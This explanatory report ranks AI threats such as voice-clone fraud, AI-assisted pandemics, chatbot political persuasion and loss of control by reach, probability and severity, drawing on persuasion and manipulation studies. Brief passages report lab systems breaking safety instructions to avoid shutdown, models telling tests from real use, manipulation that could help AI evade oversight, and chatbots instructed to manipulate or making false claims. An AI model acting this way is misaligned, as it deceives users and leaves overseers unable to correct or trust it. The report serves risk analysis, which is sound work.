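# Ranking AI threats by how many people they reach and how likely they are

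## What a ranking of AI threats compares

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people in many ways, and anyone who wants to prevent the harm has to decide what to work on first. Governments make that choice when they write laws, as do AI companies when they decide which dangers to test a new model for. Their budgets are limited, so an official who pays for a team to chase phone scammers has less money left for vaccines.

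AI threats are hard to rank because they differ so much in frequency and severity. Some happen every day and usually do little harm to each victim. Others are improbable, or have never happened, and could kill millions of people. Ranking both kinds together requires a common measure of how bad a threat is. Risk analysts developed one decades ago for hazards such as nuclear reactors, and it fits some AI threats much better than others.

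### Four threats

Political persuasion by chatbots is the AI threat that could reach the most people. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate a common worry that whoever controls a chatbot could shift what millions of people believe, and do it far more subtly than Grok did. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries, found many laboratory studies in which AI changed people's minds, but little systematic evidence that manipulation with AI is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory.

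Criminals are already defrauding people by using AI to clone the voice of a relative or a company executive and ask for money. Bengio and colleagues cite cases in which executives authorised transfers of millions. Nobody knows how common this fraud is, because victims are often too embarrassed to report it and incident databases collect individual cases, which are a poor basis for estimating a rate.

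An AI-assisted pandemic would start with a person or group that wants to build a dangerous pathogen but lacks the skill. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help such novices. It is hard to judge how much the physical work, such as getting materials, still stops people.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. In July, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that some systems in the laboratory had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The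 worst forms of loss of control are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

A topic such as "misinformation" is too vague to rank. An analyst needs a threat model, which describes who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and to whom. For example, the owner of a popular chatbot might have it argue quietly against a tax before a referendum. An analyst could try to estimate how likely that is and how many people it would reach.

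### Three questions about risk

The standard definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, whose examples are mostly about nuclear power. A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible course of events gets one line in a table, with a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the resulting damage *x*. The risk is the whole table:

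R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick also separate risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one on a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. The distinction matters for AI because much of the testing is about hazards. A model that can explain how to grow a virus is a hazard, and the risk it brings depends on who gets access and what else stands in their way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies for setting thresholds for what a model can do but none for the risk that follows.

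Many people shorten the definition to "risk is probability times consequence". Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. For a single scenario, it treats an improbable disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever their products are equal, and they are "clearly not the same thing at all". Kaplan and Garrick wanted decision makers to look at the full range of possible damage with the probability of each level. They accepted that this can be reduced to a single number, but only by losing a lot of information.

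Ranking threats means accepting that loss, at least for a first pass, because nobody can sort tables from worst to best without a rule for comparing them. It is sensible to compute the number and keep the table next to it.

### Two formulas

The usual way to combine likelihood and severity into a single number is to calculate expected harm. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, give the general formula, which multiplies the probability of each possible event by its severity and adds up the results. Two special cases of this formula cover most of what a ranking of AI threats needs.

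A diffuse harm consists of many separate small losses, with no single event that anyone could point to. For this kind:

**expected harm per year = people exposed × share harmed because of exposure × loss per person harmed**

In an invented country, scammers use voice-cloning software to phone 2 million people in a year. One in 1,000 of those people loses money because of the call, and the average loss is $800. The expected harm is 2,000,000 × 0.001 × $800, or $1.6 million a year.

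For a single large event the formula is shorter:

**expected harm per year = probability of the event in a year × loss if it happens**

Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting in any given year and would kill 5 million people. The expected harm is 0.001 × 5,000,000, or 5,000 deaths a year. But on average, nobody would die in 999 years out of 1,000, and 5 million people would die in the remaining year. The expected harm leaves out this information, which Kaplan and Garrick wanted to keep.

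Engineers often state such results in money per year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* does with euros. The scam example is in dollars and the pandemic example is in deaths, so the two results cannot go on the same scale until someone puts a dollar value on a death or converts both into a third unit.

### What goes into them

Reach is the number of people a threat could affect. A threat from chatbots could reach more than a billion people, since that many use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations panel. Exposure is the number of people who actually come into contact with the source of harm, which can be much smaller.

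Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 people a custom-built chatbot. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The researchers expected nearly everyone in that group to encounter these arguments at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, and exposure reached 60% by the end of the eight weeks.

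The effect they report is a tiny shift of 0.034 standard deviations, averaged over the whole group, including the 40% who never saw the message. Multiplying that average by the number of people exposed therefore discounts for missing exposure twice. If the message had no effect on people who never saw it, the average shift among those who did was about 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or 0.057, which is still tiny. One openly persuasive conversation, which the researchers set up inside a survey, moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times the 0.034 average. The two threat models share a topic, but their effects differ so much that an analyst has to choose one before multiplying effect by reach.

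Harm from persuasion is also harder to identify than harm from fraud. Someone who loses $800 to an impostor has clearly been harmed, but someone who changes their mind about basic income may have been manipulated or may have heard a good argument. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. Until someone defines that limit, "share harmed" has no definite value for persuasion, however well an experiment measures the change in opinion.

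A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a defined population over a defined period. Gasiola and colleagues explain that both the population and the period matter. Suppose one conversation in 10 million leads to serious harm. The risk per conversation sounds negligible, but 10 billion conversations a year would produce about 1,000 cases, and the chance of at least one is practically 100%. Both descriptions are accurate, so a company that wants a low risk rating can report the risk per conversation. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of choice "risk hacking". Stating every risk per year for the whole population prevents this form of it.

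Severity is the size of the loss if the harm occurs. It is easy to confuse with reach, but it has to be measured in units such as deaths, years of life or dollars, because the number of people affected doesn't show how badly they are harmed. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population over a wide area, though humanity could eventually recover. A chatbot that slightly annoyed all of its billion weekly users, about 12% of humanity, would meet the numerical part of that definition. Grey and Segerie clearly have worse harms in mind, since their historical examples include the Black Death.

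### Counting only what AI adds

Scams, propaganda and attempts to make biological weapons all existed before chatbots, so a ranking of AI threats should count only the harm that AI adds. Estimating that harm requires a comparison with a world in which people don't use AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines AI risk in terms of events "caused or exacerbated by AI". If AI makes an event worse but doesn't cause it, the ranking should count only the additional harm.

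In the invented country with the phone scams, the police might count 5,000 people who lost money to cloned voices. If 3,000 of them would have lost the same amount to an old-fashioned impostor that year anyway, AI is responsible for the other 2,000, which is the 1 in 1,000 from the formula. An analyst who used the police figure would make the harm from AI look two and a half times as large as it is.

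Murray and colleagues build this comparison into their method. They first estimate the risk without AI from historical rates and case studies, then ask experts how much AI would change the number of people who try, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage follows. To apply the same steps to the pandemic example, suppose that without AI one group a year would make an attempt, with a 1 in 2,500 chance of success. With AI, two groups try, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance. The yearly probability rises from 0.0004 to about 0.001, so AI accounts for 3,000 of the 5,000 expected deaths. More than half of that increase comes from the extra group, which would not show up in a test of how much a model helps one person in a laboratory.

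AI persuasion can look much less impressive when it is compared with human persuasion. Bengio and colleagues summarise an experiment with 8,221 participants in which AI-written propaganda shifted opinion by about 21 percentage points, while real covert propaganda written by people shifted it by 23. The AI text was very effective compared with no message, but it added nothing per reader compared with the human propaganda it would replace. AI could still make matters worse by making such text cheap enough to produce in bulk, though Bengio and colleagues point out that distributing a message often costs more than writing it.

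Loss of control differs from the other three threats because it cannot happen in a world without AI. Murray and colleagues note that it therefore has no baseline to subtract, so the whole risk counts as added. This simplifies the calculation, but the risk is harder to estimate because the historical record used for the other three doesn't cover it. Murray and colleagues also do not claim that their method works for more diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

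### "Speculative" does not mean small

People often sort AI threats into ordinary ones, such as fraud, and speculative ones, such as loss of control. These labels describe the state of the evidence, though they sound like a ranking.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a risk speculative when it is uncertain whether the true risk is zero, and when more research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. By contrast, an analyst may put the chance of nuclear war over the next decade at 10%, and no further research will turn that into a yes or a no. By this standard, they consider catastrophic misalignment, in which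 an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended, by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss.

The definition of a speculative risk doesn't depend on the size of the damage, which can be large for an asteroid. The disagreement is about how to treat risks labeled speculative. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to creating a category for them and then giving it low priority. The objection looks right. If research can settle whether a risk is zero, that is a reason to do the research early, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want more money for it.

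There may also be no tool that measures the risk of losing control of AI as reliably as a telescope measures an orbit. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, which makes a reassuring test result weaker evidence of safety. But waiting for conclusive evidence is also risky when the systems change faster than anyone can study them, a problem they call the "evidence dilemma".

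Persuasion also fits the labels badly. Chatbots are very ordinary technology, but the quiet kind of persuasion may well count as speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Velez and colleagues estimated that eight weeks of it would move votes on a hypothetical ballot proposal by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Zero is well inside that range, and a larger experiment could narrow it.

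Persuasion can also be catastrophic. Grey and Segerie's list of catastrophic risks includes the failure of democratic institutions under sustained disinformation campaigns that use AI. So "persuasion" needs at least two lines in the table, one for many small shifts of opinion and one for the collapse of a political system. Bengio and colleagues add that manipulation could help AI systems evade human oversight, which would make it a step toward loss of control. Kaplan and Garrick asked for categories that do not overlap, so that case belongs only under loss of control.

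## How many people a persuasive message reaches

In many studies of persuasion, researchers show a message to people who have agreed to read it and then measure what changes. This gives the effect per exposure, but not how many people would come across the message in ordinary life, which can matter far more than how convincing it is.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

Some of the best measurements come from early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. Many people thought Americans were turning down the COVID-19 vaccine because of false stories on social media. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tested that explanation in a 2024 study in *Science*. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they reasoned that content must be both persuasive and widely seen to change behaviour on a large scale. So they estimated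 persuasiveness and exposure separately and then combined them.

The researchers measured persuasiveness in two survey experiments, which the vaccine news site VaccineNation describes. In the first, 8,603 Americans said how willing they were to get vaccinated, saw either a neutral post or one of 40 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, and then answered again. A single false claim lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 10,122 people and 90 vaccine articles that had been popular on Facebook. Other participants rated the headlines on qualities such as how surprising, plausible or politically slanted they were. The only rating that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for your health. Once the researchers took that rating into account, whether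 the headline was true made no significant difference to its effect.

This let them predict the effect of links they had never tested. Using more ratings from the public and language-processing software, they estimated the effect of 13,206 links about the vaccine, all of which Facebook users had shared publicly more than 100 times. They then weighted each link's predicted effect by its number of views, which Facebook had released, and added up the results.

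The links got 2.7 billion views in total. Those that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation got 8.7 million, or 0.3%. Facebook had about 233 million users in the United States, so even if each of those 8.7 million views came from a different person, fewer than 4% of users saw a flagged link. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine, many of them from respectable newspapers, got hundreds of millions of views. The most viewed was a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. It got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article said that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media never click through to the article.

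Flagged Facebook links did more damage per view than unflagged sceptical ones, but the unflagged links did more damage in total. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that, averaged over all US users, flagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points, while unflagged sceptical links lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

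By a rough calculation, exposure explains nearly all of the 46-fold difference. The flagged links got 8.7 million views, or 0.037 for each of the 233 million users. At 1.5 points per view, that is a loss of 0.056 points per user, close to the published 0.05. If an unflagged link did less than 1.5 points of damage per view, the average user must have seen more than 1.5 of them to lose 2.28 points. That means over 350 million views, at least 40 times as many as the flagged links got.

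Flagged links got so few views partly because Facebook deliberately showed them to fewer people, so the ratio doesn't show that this safeguard was pointless. To do as much damage as the unflagged stories, the flagged links would have needed around 400 million views, or 15% of the total, and it is hard to say how close they would have come if Facebook had left them alone. The data also leave out false claims that spread as photos, videos or plain text rather than links, and including them could narrow the gap.

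The total is less certain than the ratio. Adding up views this way assumes that a tenth alarming headline moves a reader as much as the first, which seems unlikely. The total also counts lost intentions to get vaccinated, which may not all have led to missed vaccinations. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen gives a rough estimate that about 3 million more people might have been vaccinated without this content. Since 2.3% of 233 million is 5.4 million, the estimate seems to assume that a little over half of the lost intentions led to missed vaccinations.

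Fact-checkers look for the most blatant falsehoods, which amounts to ranking content by its effect per exposure. Allen wants platforms to also prioritize reviewing posts from the accounts with the most followers. Anyone who ranks AI threats only by testing how persuasive models are risks repeating the fact-checkers' mistake of overlooking how many people a message reaches.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

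Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied similar reasoning to chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They drew on the political scientist John Zaller's two-step account of persuasion, in which a voter must first receive a message and can then accept it or not. Most research on AI persuasion had looked only at acceptance. Chen and colleagues measured acceptance in two experiments with a total of 10,417 people, then tried to buy exposure.

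The first experiment was about whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge to residents. Some participants talked to a chatbot that argued in favour. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with instructions based on training materials for door-to-door canvassers. It introduced itself to half of these people as an AI and to the other half as a teacher from Texas called Nicole, but this made no difference. Another group watched a three-minute video of a real teacher, which the researchers picked because it had worked very well in an earlier study. A control group watched something unrelated.

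The chatbot and the video were equally persuasive. Compared with the control group, support for the tuition policy was 15.5 percentage points higher after the chatbot and 15.7 points higher after the video. Five weeks later, both effects had shrunk to about 7 points.

Campaigns rarely get three minutes of anyone's time, so the second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It covered three issues and included one conservative position, against raising the minimum wage. The chatbot did slightly better than the advertisement on the minimum wage and immigration. It did clearly worse on whether transgender people should be able to use the restroom that matches the gender they live as, raising support by 6 points while the advertisement raised it by 10. Across all three issues combined, the two differed by only 0.1 points.

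So people who received the message were about as likely to accept it from a chatbot as from a video. Any real-world difference between the two would have to come from how much it costs to get people to receive the message.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues used a lasting effect of 5 percentage points for both methods, so 100 exposures produce five additional supporters. Their appendix gives 7 points for the tuition question, but 5 is closer to the average of the three questions they asked. Using 7 would lower all the prices below by the same proportion. They call each additional supporter a vote, which is generous, since someone can change their mind about tuition and still vote for the same party.

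They tried three ways of finding people to talk to the chatbot:

- Advertisements on Meta's platforms invited people to chat. These cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message, or $3.63 each. Generating the chatbot's replies added about five cents. Dividing $3.68 by 0.05 gives $74 per vote.
- A second set of advertisements offered $1 for a conversation. This brought the price down to $2.64 per conversation and $53 per vote, although 59% of the people who opened the chat never wrote anything.
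- On Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, a conversation cost $2.39, which gives $48 per vote.

The comparison was an unskippable YouTube advertisement, which campaign professionals said cost about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election, or five cents per view. With an effect of 5 points, that would be $1 per vote. But survey participants have to watch the video and know they should pay attention, unlike YouTube viewers. The researchers therefore asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would remain in a real campaign. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%, which raises the estimate from $1 to $100 per vote.

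The published comparison is between $48 to $74 for a chatbot that works as well as it did in the survey and $100 for an advertisement that has lost 99% of its effect. The table shows the prices with the same loss of effect applied to both.

| Share of the survey effect left in real life | Advertisement, per vote | Chatbot with recruitment, per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |
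| 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80 to $120 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |

A view of the advertisement costs five cents and a conversation costs $2.39 to $3.68, so in every row the conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much.

The chatbot probably keeps more of its effect than the advertisement does, because someone who clicks on an invitation and types out an opinion is more attentive than someone waiting for a YouTube video. But even if the chatbot kept all of its effect, the advertisement would be cheaper than any of the three chatbot methods as long as it kept a little over 2% of its own. The published ranking therefore holds only under the experts' most pessimistic answers. Chen and colleagues also concede that their figure for the chatbot's full effect may be too high, because their survey participants seemed more willing to engage than the people who came from Meta.

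The $7 is also uncertain because it depends on 12 experts' guesses. Chen and colleagues used the lowest guess because field experiments often find that campaigns have almost no effect, and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. But the experts were asked how much of the immediate effect would remain after one day, and the researchers applied the answer to an effect that had already faded for five weeks, so they counted some of the fading twice. Google's own price range for these advertisements, $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, is also far below $50. At those prices, and using the 14%, a vote would cost between about 40 cents and $1.20.

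Correcting the comparison strengthens the paper's main conclusion that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods. It also means the paper is not evidence that chatbots persuade voters at half the price.

Chen and colleagues say that advertisements are much easier to scale up than chatbot conversations, but the difference in votes depends on how much of the survey effect the advertisements retain. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign would reach 42 million viewers, which would yield 21,000 votes at 1% of the survey effect. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation to the chatbot on Meta, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the invitation to 42 million people would yield roughly 19,000 votes. The YouTube campaign would do far better than that only at a more realistic 14% of the survey effect, which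 would yield 294,000 votes.

Chatbots have become more persuasive since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that models from 2025 beat campaign advertisements, whereas earlier chatbots had only matched them. On immigration, the models raised support by 20 points on average and the advertisement raised it by 13.5, although the chatbots' effect was measured only right after the conversation. This hardly affects the cost comparison, because doubling a chatbot's persuasiveness would only halve its cost per vote, and recruitment made it about 50 times too expensive.

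### When nobody has to be recruited

Almost all of the $3.68 went on finding someone to talk to. Without that, a persuasive conversation costs about five cents, the same as one view of the advertisement at election prices. The price per vote then falls to $1 if the full effect holds, or $7 if 14% of it does. The extra cost is lower still for a company whose users are already chatting, because it would have generated a reply anyway.

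Only someone who controls what the chatbot tells people gets this price. A political campaign that rents a model and builds its own chatbot still has to find an audience. So the cost calculation covers only the campaign, not an owner who quietly changes a popular chatbot's instructions. Chen, Kalla and Le raise a third possibility, that a malicious outsider gains control of a system people already rely on for political information.

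Outsiders can also now buy some of this attention through advertisements in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports tens of thousands of advertisers. But there is no obvious reason to expect an advertisement next to an answer to persuade people the way a conversation does.

A chatbot's owner also has trouble reaching people with a persuasive message, because few conversations are on the right topic. People who answered the Meta invitation knew that they were going to discuss immigration, but someone who opens a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet doesn't bring it up. Users also notice when a chatbot keeps changing the subject, as they did with Grok. Velez and colleagues ran into the same problem with their hidden arguments about basic income.

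Suppose 20 million voters use the same chatbot every week, and its owner wants to sway a referendum. Velez and colleagues' best estimate was an average shift of 1 percentage point, including people who never saw an argument. That would be 200,000 votes. Their margin of error runs from 320,000 votes lost to 740,000 gained, and the estimate may be high for ordinary use because the researchers had nudged people toward the topic. Winning 200,000 votes with advertisements would cost $1.4 million at $7 a vote or $20 million at $100 a vote. A well-funded national campaign could afford either. The owner's main advantage may be secrecy, since opponents can see and answer an advertisement but not an argument in somebody else's private chat.

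### How many people use chatbots, and for what

The potential audience is very large. By late September 2026, OpenAI was claiming 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. A month later, the head of Google's parent company said the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Meta claimed 1 billion monthly users for its assistant in May 2025 and has not updated the figure since. Grok had 117 million monthly users in March 2026.

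These numbers can't be added together, because many people use more than one chatbot, and they are hard to compare. OpenAI counts weekly users, while Google and Meta count monthly users, which gives a higher total for the same level of use. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) points out that the 1 billion active users OpenAI announced in July covered all its products, including a programming tool. Outside estimates can be much lower than the companies' own. In May, the analytics firm Sensor Tower put Gemini at 662 million monthly users, when Google was announcing 900 million. Part of the difference may come from how each counts people who encounter Gemini inside another product. An estimate of exposure has little reason to include someone who opens the assistant by accident once a month.

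Exposure can also grow while the number of users stays the same. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of new accounts and found that after six months people were sending 50% more messages a day than when they signed up. They had also tried twice as many kinds of task. In another 2026 announcement, OpenAI reported that search use in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year. That may matter more for persuasion than the total number of messages, since people who search are often looking for facts they don't know.

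It is much less clear how many conversations touch on anything a manipulator would care about. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarises a 2025 study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, which sorted ChatGPT conversations by purpose. Practical guidance made up 28.3% of them, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. These categories are too broad to show what share involved news, politics, health or personal decisions. Seeking information includes looking up both a candidate's record and a train time. Someone deciding whether to vaccinate a child might be seeking information or guidance, and a request to polish a letter to a senator counts as writing.

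Any estimate of total harm depends heavily on the missing figure, the share of conversations that are political. If a billion people each have ten conversations a week and 1% are political, that makes 100 million political conversations a week. At 0.1%, it is 10 million. The harm estimate changes by the same factor of ten, which is far larger than the difference in persuasiveness between a 2025 chatbot and a campaign advertisement.

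Allen, Watts and Rand could work out the equivalent number for Facebook because a link is the same for everyone and Facebook had released the view counts. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, so there is no list of items to count. The companies could still estimate the number by sampling messages. For its study of new accounts, OpenAI ran messages through a classifier with 53 categories of use. A similar classifier for political and medical topics would show how often people raise them, but the companies would have to check the chatbot's answers separately to find out whether they were slanted.

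## How much one exposure changes beliefs and behaviour

People who spend about nine minutes with a chatbot that argues for one side of a political issue end up roughly 10 points closer to that side, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who have no persuasive conversation. This estimate comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), which reports three experiments covering 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again.

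OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points in its August 2024 version and by 11.8 points in its March 2025 version. A 200-word message from GPT-4o was enough to move people by 6.1 points, and talking to the model added about 3 more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interaction was not clearly better than a generic message, but a 3-point gap is easy to miss in experiments of its smaller size.

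These are points on a rating scale. An average shift of 10 could mean that everybody moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. The formula for expected harm needs the share of people harmed, which an average rating doesn't provide.

### Facts, including false ones

Tailoring the message to each reader, a common fear about AI persuasion, added only 0.4 points in the *Science* experiments, even though some versions of the chatbot had the person's age, party and reasons for holding their view. Model size mattered a little more, as a tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's main training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points.

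Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model responds, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be equally large, so the gap between them probably comes from post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. On open models, which anyone can download and modify, this added 2.3 points and made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A threat model that includes only the companies with the largest systems would therefore leave out many possible persuaders.

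Models were also more persuasive when researchers told them to concentrate on facts and evidence. The effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, which the paper reports as a 27% gain. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

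Many of the extra claims were false. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use information. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people, since telling one model to make things up slightly increased its false claims without making it more persuasive.

The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, so its user would read nearly seven false claims, compared with about one in the study's average conversation. Those false beliefs are harmful in themselves, and they are easier to count than changes of opinion that may have been reasonable.

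### Votes are harder to move than opinions

In the companion study in *Nature*, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for a real candidate before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. That is about four times the effect of a traditional political advertisement, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). In Canada the shift was about 10 points.

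The participants also said whom they would vote for if the election were that day. In the United States, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with a chatbot that supported her, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with one that supported him. In Canada, the Liberal Mark Carney gained 5.0 points. His Conservative rival Pierre Poilievre gained 7.2, but only 2.5 when the chatbot was told to avoid facts and evidence.

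Lin and colleagues also report larger differences, up to 9.8 points in Canada, between people who talked to one candidate's chatbot and people who talked to the rival's. Because each chatbot was trying to win people over to its own candidate, this gap overstates what one campaign could gain on its own. The smaller before-and-after numbers are a better estimate of that gain, although some of the change could come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

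The American effect may be smaller because nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that information persuades voters more easily when it is about candidates they know less well. If that is right, the effect measured in a presidential race will be smaller than the effect in a race for county judge or a vote on an obscure ballot measure.

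### Manipulation about money, health and policy

Most of this research doesn't separate manipulation from honest argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tries to separate them. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exaggerating a danger. Its nine studies had 10,101 participants in total and covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the United States and India.

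In each study, a third of the participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro with explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics for a hidden goal, such as getting them to prefer a risky investment fund. Another third talked to the model when it had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it was not supposed to deceive anyone. The rest flipped over cards with one-sided arguments. Because this comparison group also saw one-sided arguments, the experiment measures only the additional effect of a chatbot, which is smaller than its total effect.

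The results appear in the paper as odds ratios, which can make an effect look bigger than it is. In finance, the odds of reversing an initial preference were 3.4 times as high with the manipulative chatbot as with the cards, but the share of people who did so rose from 35% to 65%, which is less than double. These percentages come from the paper's counts of participants:

| | Reversed their view: cards | Chatbot with a goal | Chatbot told to manipulate | Put up money: cards | Chatbot with a goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
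|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The first three columns include only people who initially disagreed with the goal. "Put up money" means giving up part of a bonus to donate to a campaign group, invest in the chosen fund or try a food supplement. Only the increases in finance were clearly larger than chance would explain. The funds and supplements were fictitious. Someone who has just heard of the "Future Innovation Fund" has little reason to resist, so these numbers probably overstate how easily a chatbot could persuade someone to change a real pension plan.

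DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), concludes that success in one area doesn't predict success in another and that the AI was least effective on health. But the manipulative chatbot reversed the views of 55% of the people who disagreed with it on health and only 49% on policy. Health may rank last because the cards the chatbot was compared with there, which looked like reviews from other customers, were already so convincing, a possibility Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge. Compared with seeing no message at all, the chatbot may mislead people as easily about a supplement as about a policy.

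They also distinguish efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour, from propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative tactics. They measured propensity only in the policy conversations. At least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt, appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was explicitly instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the chatbots with and without those instructions were about equally effective on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, while attacks on an out-group were associated with more.

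A company that reduces the number of manipulative replies may not reduce the number of people its model misleads. Akbulut and colleagues consider manipulation harmful even when it fails, which is a good reason to count attempts, but a ranking by expected harm needs data on how often those attempts succeed. The count is also rough, because another language model did the scoring, and it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples and 57% of the time on difficult ones.

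Results from one country may not carry over to others. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States, sometimes changing their beliefs less and committing money more often. Most large persuasion experiments have used British or American participants, but chatbot users live all over the world.

### From a changed mind to an act

People can change their minds without acting on it, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people in the UK signed real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first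 experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

The chatbots that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment, neither distinguishable from zero. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst of the eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

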